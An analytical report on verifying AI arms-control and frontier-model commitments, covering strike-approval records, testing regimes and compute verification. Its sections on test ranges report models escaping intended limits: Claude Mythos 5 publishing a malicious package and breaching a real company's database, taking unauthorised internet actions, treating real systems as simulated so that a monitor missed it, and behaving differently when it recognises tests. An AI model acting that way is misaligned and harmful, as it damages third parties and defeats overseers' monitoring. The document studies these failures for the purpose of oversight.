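Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The fullest account of what they agreed on weapons comes from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) But he also said that "no major military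 operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second promise covers much less, because a single drone strike is a military decision but almost never a major operation. Under it, one officer could launch a campaign and leave every strike in it to machines.

Chinese and American accounts of Shenzhen also differ in emphasis. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi wanted both governments to address AI's security risks and keep people in charge of it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) led with Trump's opposition to international rules. The report carried by AsiaOne gives only Bessent's spoken account of the agreement and quotes no written text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side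 had explained how the agreement would work.

None of these accounts includes a way to check the commitment. The incident channel comes closest, since each side could use it to ask about a suspicious strike, but it would have only the other side's word for the answer. The two governments have chances to add more. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A useful first step would be to publish one agreed sentence stating the commitment, because an inspector would not currently know which promise to check.

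### Whether partial checks are worth having

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, as Altmann quotes it, found arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it also recommended looking for technical means of verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen, and attempts to read a neural network's inner workings cannot yet give conclusive evidence.

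That argument is strongest against promises about how a model will behave, such as a promise that it will never mistake an ambulance for a tank. Checking human approval, for example whether a person pressed a button at 14:02 before the missile left at 14:03, does not require understanding the neural network. An inspector can also count missiles, consoles and operators. The sceptics and Altmann are right that nobody can certify a drone in advance, but that does not mean nobody can check a strike afterwards.

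Supporters of partial measures also point out that states respect some rules without any inspection. Gubrud and Altmann say states regularly observe the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, though neither ban has a compliance mechanism. Rules on autonomous weapons would be harder to keep, because a blinding laser gives an army little that it can't get another way, while removing human control saves seconds. Altmann accepts that against an equal enemy those seconds can decide who loses a weapon first.

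In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann rely on deterrence. They argue that sealed records, routine inspections and each state's own intelligence would together make cheating too risky for its "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". Those benefits look less hypothetical now that the Pentagon is setting up a command for autonomous weapons. Delay is also a problem, because a state that loses a battle to unapproved swarms gains little from proof of the breach a year later.

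After-the-fact checking therefore suits some purposes much better than others. It could help establish who was responsible for a strike on civilians, or whether a force fighting a weaker enemy kept its word, because those questions still matter a year later. It can do little to reassure two great powers that each fear a sudden attack by machines. Gubrud and Altmann consider their scheme sufficient for weapons aimed at people and non-strategic targets, but say that strategic weapons may need stronger measures.

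Even in the easier cases, an orderly archive of sealed approvals could give false comfort, because the operators might be approving everything. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reporting how long approvals took and how often operators refused, as well as whether an approval existed. A force whose operators approved 1,000 out of 1,000 proposals in two seconds each would still comply with the letter of most drafts, but everyone could see that its operators had approved every proposal within seconds.

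Starting would take little, because armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks and would mainly have to add the hashing software and the glass boxes. Altmann suggests that states could begin before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes and confirming on request that a recording is authentic. States would benefit because they could answer a false accusation by releasing a record sealed on the day of the attack. They would have to start sealing records before any accusation, since a seal added afterwards would prove nothing.

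## Whether military assurance works for general-purpose AI models

A laboratory could certify the drone's confirmation step because the step does a single task, but one language model at a headquarters might translate intercepted messages, write software and draft a list of targets. The commitments that rival governments discuss for advanced AI concern general-purpose models like this, and military testers have much less experience with them than with single-purpose systems.

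### A system without a single task

The drone has an operating envelope because engineers can list what affects it, such as wind, jamming and terrain, but nobody can write such a list for a model that accepts any text. Suppose a headquarters uses a model for 20 tasks in 10 languages, with five levels of access to other software. That makes 1,000 combinations, and 299 clean runs on each would take 299,000 runs. A computer can do them far faster than a crew can fly 299 sorties, so runs are easier to collect for models than for drones. But someone has to judge whether each answer was right, and users may later give the model tasks that the tests didn't cover.

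A defence ministry can define the conditions a general-purpose model is approved for by assuring one use instead of the whole model. It could clear a single version to summarise English maintenance reports, with fixed instructions and no network connection, and treat everything else as untested. But the ministry would lose much of the flexibility that made the model worth buying.

Updates add to the testing load. If the Pentagon gets each new model within 30 days of release, as it wants, and repeats the 299,000 runs for a new version every month, it needs about 10,000 runs a day. The supplier can also change how the system behaves for users without retraining the model, for instance by adjusting the filters that block dangerous requests, so a test record has to name the filters as well as the model version. US government testers often receive models with safeguards reduced or removed, according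 to NIST (2026), the American standards agency. This is a good way to learn the worst a model can do, but the results describe a configuration that ordinary users never get.

A general-purpose model can also act through other software. The drone's fuel and missile limit the damage it can do by mistake, but a model with a network connection can do damage wherever that connection leads, including on computers whose owners don't know about the test.

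### When the test range fails

AI models reached real-world systems during testing several times in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and announced three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

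The same outside partner had built all four exercises. Each required a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look. They stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. Anthropic says neither company knew about the error.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database.

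Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Its researchers later re-ran the Mythos 5 transcript from various points with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that the systems were real barely changed the model's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. The company now blames the models as well as the range, saying the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It also says it relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs.

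A test range therefore needs an assurance case of its own, with at least four claims:

- The range is sealed. A script that tried to open a public website from the test machine before each run would probably have exposed the error.
- The model's instructions say which systems it may attack.
- Someone can stop a run in time. These runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a person watching a screen is not enough.
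- The logs are complete, and investigators can find every run that had a connection.

The third claim is harder to support than it looks. When Anthropic tested its monitoring tools on the incidents afterwards, its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. In the X-62A trials, the safety pilots aboard were a more dependable check because they could see the other aircraft for themselves.

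Sealing the range would not solve every problem either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation that will last at least eight weeks. Allies would save money by sharing one test range, but any fault in it would affect all of them. Anthropic had a similar problem when a partner's error affected four models.

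### Tests that a model can recognise

The 299-run rule assumes that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose a model fails in 5% of real cases but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. If p is the failure rate in use and d is the share of tests recognised, testers will see a failure rate of

p × (1 − d) = 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%

At that rate, there is about a 22% chance that 299 tests would all miss the problem. If the model recognised no tests, that chance would be less than one in a million. More runs help reveal the problem if the model recognises only some tests, but not if it recognises all of them.

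Anthropic's evidence suggests that tests can also overstate how harmfully a model would behave on real systems. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and tested two newer models in it, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on real systems, or they might write that those are simulated too, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about how far the result generalises.

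The experiments also show that one version's test results can be a poor guide to the next version's behaviour. In a related exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The two newer models engaged in such behaviour about 30% of the time. A ministry that tested one version and fielded another would have greatly overestimated or underestimated the risk.

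Testers can reduce the problem by mixing test cases into ordinary work and making them look like the rest of it. A headquarters could add a few false reports to the hundreds its model summarises each day and count how many it passes on without a warning. This works for harmless tasks, but nobody should test a live strike system by planting a false target in it.

### What defence practice has and what it lacks

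Defence ministries already have security-cleared testers who work apart from the project office, guarded sites, and networks physically separate from the internet. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials can refuse to field an autonomous weapon, though a waiver can bypass them. Ministries are also large customers. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that companies working with the White House on unpublished safety measures in August were offering ideas in order to keep their federal contracts.

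Civilian testing has begun to borrow from military assurance. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, signed agreements in May 2026 that allow evaluators from across government to take part in testing in classified settings. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency has a key role in a voluntary testing programme and wants access to all AI models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part.

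The AUKUS trials and NATO's project self-assessments produced no published scores. This is typical of defence testing, and it is a serious weakness when the aim is to convince outsiders.

Military testers don't have settled measures for these models either. The Pentagon's 2024 test manual leaves out generative AI. Civilians are not far ahead, since the first benchmark from the partnership between CAISI and the company Scale AI, on chemistry risks, came out only in late October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). (The extra S reflects a change of name.)

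The Pentagon also changed its policies in 2026, so a foreign partner could not tell which American test standard it would be joining.

### Civilian testers and the power to say no

Five leading developers now have agreements with CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in May, and by then the agency had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, The Decoder reports. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to demand access to them.

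Developers assess their own models too. In civilian use, an assurance case that a model is safe enough to train, use or release is called a *safety case*. OpenAI introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. The company's earlier governance framework, OpenAI (2026), explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. The framework applies to externally released models and, in some cases, to internal ones.

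On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. Its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*) and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for legislation on 30 November:

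1. Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
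4. A model much more capable than its predecessors could not help to build the next one until a waiting period had passed.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter commentary *AI*, Amodei's preference for the fifth element is to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards, rather than to cap computing power. Parekh calls the second and fifth elements together close to a licence to train.

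| Arrangement | Who tests | Who can stop a system | What binds the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon review of autonomous weapons | Military testers | Senior officials | Department policy and contracts |
| CAISI and the UK institute | Government evaluators | The developer | Voluntary agreement |
| Developer's safety case | Mostly its own staff | Its own management | Company policy and some legal duties |
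| Amodei's proposal | Agencies or licensed outsiders | The government | A statute, if Congress passes one |

Defence ministries can already refuse their own weapons, and Amodei's proposal would bring that power into civilian law. He argues that voluntary measures fail if a single company defects. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his ideas met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a Columbia University professor quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects the administration to veto anything they pass.

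The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does cover a model that its developer also sells to civilians, and it imposes extra duties if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. If a ministry builds a targeting system on that model for its own use, the act does not cover the targeting system. The ministry could read the supplier's civilian risk assessment, but the act would not require anyone to assess the model for use in targeting.

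### Limits on training, checked through hardware

One proposed commitment, a cap on how much computing power a state or company may use to train a model, is easier to check than a promise that a person approves every strike. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives three reasons for focusing on computing power: large training runs need visible buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted. A cap comes closer to meeting the first requirement for a verifiable commitment, a precise promise, than to meeting the others.

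Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors must check that the declared work was what the state said it was, and that there was no undeclared work. Combining several of their methods would look like this:

1. A state declares its large data centres and what each one ran.
2. Devices that both sides have vetted record the data passing between chips.
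3. A small computer cluster that both sides trust re-runs parts of the declared training and compares the results.
4. Power meters and other sensors give an estimate of the total computing done, and the declared work has to add up to it. This is the same idea as counting missiles to find undeclared strikes.
5. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies look for data centres missing from the list.

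Baker and colleagues believe states could eventually be confident in such a system, but say its technical parts can probably be circumvented until research advances. One missing piece is a recorder that neither side can rig. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design, which is still some way from a device in a data centre. Software that recognises training from power and network data has reached 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but according to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

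Chips that count their own operations would be better still, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. A treaty relying on them could hardly work before 2032. Ansari rates the mechanisms that treaties need most as the least mature.

Hidden data centres are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden chips is the first check to fail as the permitted amount of computing falls. Satellites reliably spot sites above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 chips of the H100 type, and might miss smaller ones. The time such a site needs for a training run is

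seconds = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)

A site with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations at 40% of capacity. A site a tenth of that size, probably invisible from space, would take less than ten months. A cap near the European threshold would therefore be very hard to enforce by satellite, but the smaller site would need centuries to reach a cap a thousand times higher.

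Purchase records fill part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include chips with no known owner. New chips are easier to trace because very few firms can make them.

A cheap way to check a chip's location may be available sooner. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive, whereas visits by inspectors are well established and invasive.

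If states trust none of these devices, the fallback is to switch the chips off while a rival's inspectors watch. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that this would also end the income from running existing models, making restraint much more expensive.

### Shared tests before release

The other proposal is that states agree on tests every very capable model must pass before release. A test might measure how much the model helps a novice make a chemical weapon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of such tests as a separate problem from finding chips or checking training runs.

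The main risk is that the developer submits one model and releases another. To guard against this, the developer could first seal the model with a hash, as in the scheme for strike records. Testers from both states would run the agreed tests at a site they had inspected together and report only the scores. After release, inspectors would collect some of the model's public answers and check whether the sealed copy gives the same ones. A model can answer the same question slightly differently each time, and Baker and colleagues list this variation among the problems to solve.

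A passing score would still be subject to the problems described above, including that models may recognize when they are being tested and that the measures are immature. Baker and colleagues add that states could verify a technical rule perfectly and still not know whether it reduces the danger. Sharing the tests is also risky, because a rival can learn from a good chemical weapons test what the other side knows about making them.

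Testing before release can also come too late. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during its own evaluations, and one involved a research model that the company never meant to release. A shared test would need to happen before wide internal use, so both governments would have to learn that the model exists.

### The parts armed forces could supply

Defence organisations could do some of this work better than civilian institutes:

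- Their cleared testers and isolated sites suit tests on weapons knowledge, with the model's safeguards off.
- Their electronic warfare and cyber units could attack the network recorders and power sensors before any treaty relied on them. TORVICE, the AUKUS trial in which one country jammed the others' vehicles, is a good pattern. Baker and colleagues call for this kind of adversarial testing.
- Intelligence agencies already search for hidden facilities, and national intelligence is one of the six layers of checking in Baker and colleagues' scheme.
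- Inspectors with arms-control experience know how to seal equipment and track who has handled it.
- Defence buyers could require data centres that serve them to install the recorders, which would create a first market.

Military testers could not set the threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous, since that is a political decision that needs civilian science. Nor could they serve as neutral inspectors, because a rival will not accept a report from its adversary's army. The Pentagon can also decline to field a model, but its testers cannot stop a company from selling it to everyone else.

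### NATO or AUKUS as a first venue

There are practical reasons to start among allies. AUKUS has only three members, and they already exchange most controlled technology without a licence. The United States and Britain each have an institute that tests unreleased models. Allies would repair a failed experiment, but rivals may mistake the failure for cheating. Britain's joint project on nuclear verification with Norway, an ally without nuclear weapons, is a precedent.

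The obvious objection to an agreement among NATO allies is that it would leave out China. US Vice President Vance, quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, answered a question about pausing dangerous AI development by asking whether China would pause too, and an agreement among allies cannot settle that. It would not cover the chip supply either. Of the main firms in Koopmanschap and Barten's account, ASML and Micron are based in NATO countries (the Netherlands and the US), but TSMC is Taiwanese, and Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean.

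Beijing might also see a military alliance's test programme as preparation to gain an advantage. Amodei's plan has a similar tension, since he wants to coordinate with China on safety while the United States blocks China's access to chips. These controls leave fewer chips to count in China, but they give Beijing less reason to open its data centres.

Alliances also push for faster adoption. NATO told its AI review board in 2022 not to slow adoption unnecessarily, and AUKUS's latest fact sheet no longer mentions responsible AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the White House accord as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. Officials under that pressure may choose tests that their own models will pass, and classification would hide the choice.

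The allies are therefore suited to building the equipment but not to making the commitment. The AUKUS partners could run a contest in which one hides a training run on 1,000 chips and the other two try to find it using declarations, sensors and power data. If they caught all of 30 independent attempts, they could claim a detection rate of at least 90% for that kind of cheating, at 95% confidence. They would then have to publish the results, including any misses, and the design, so that Chinese engineers could try to beat it.
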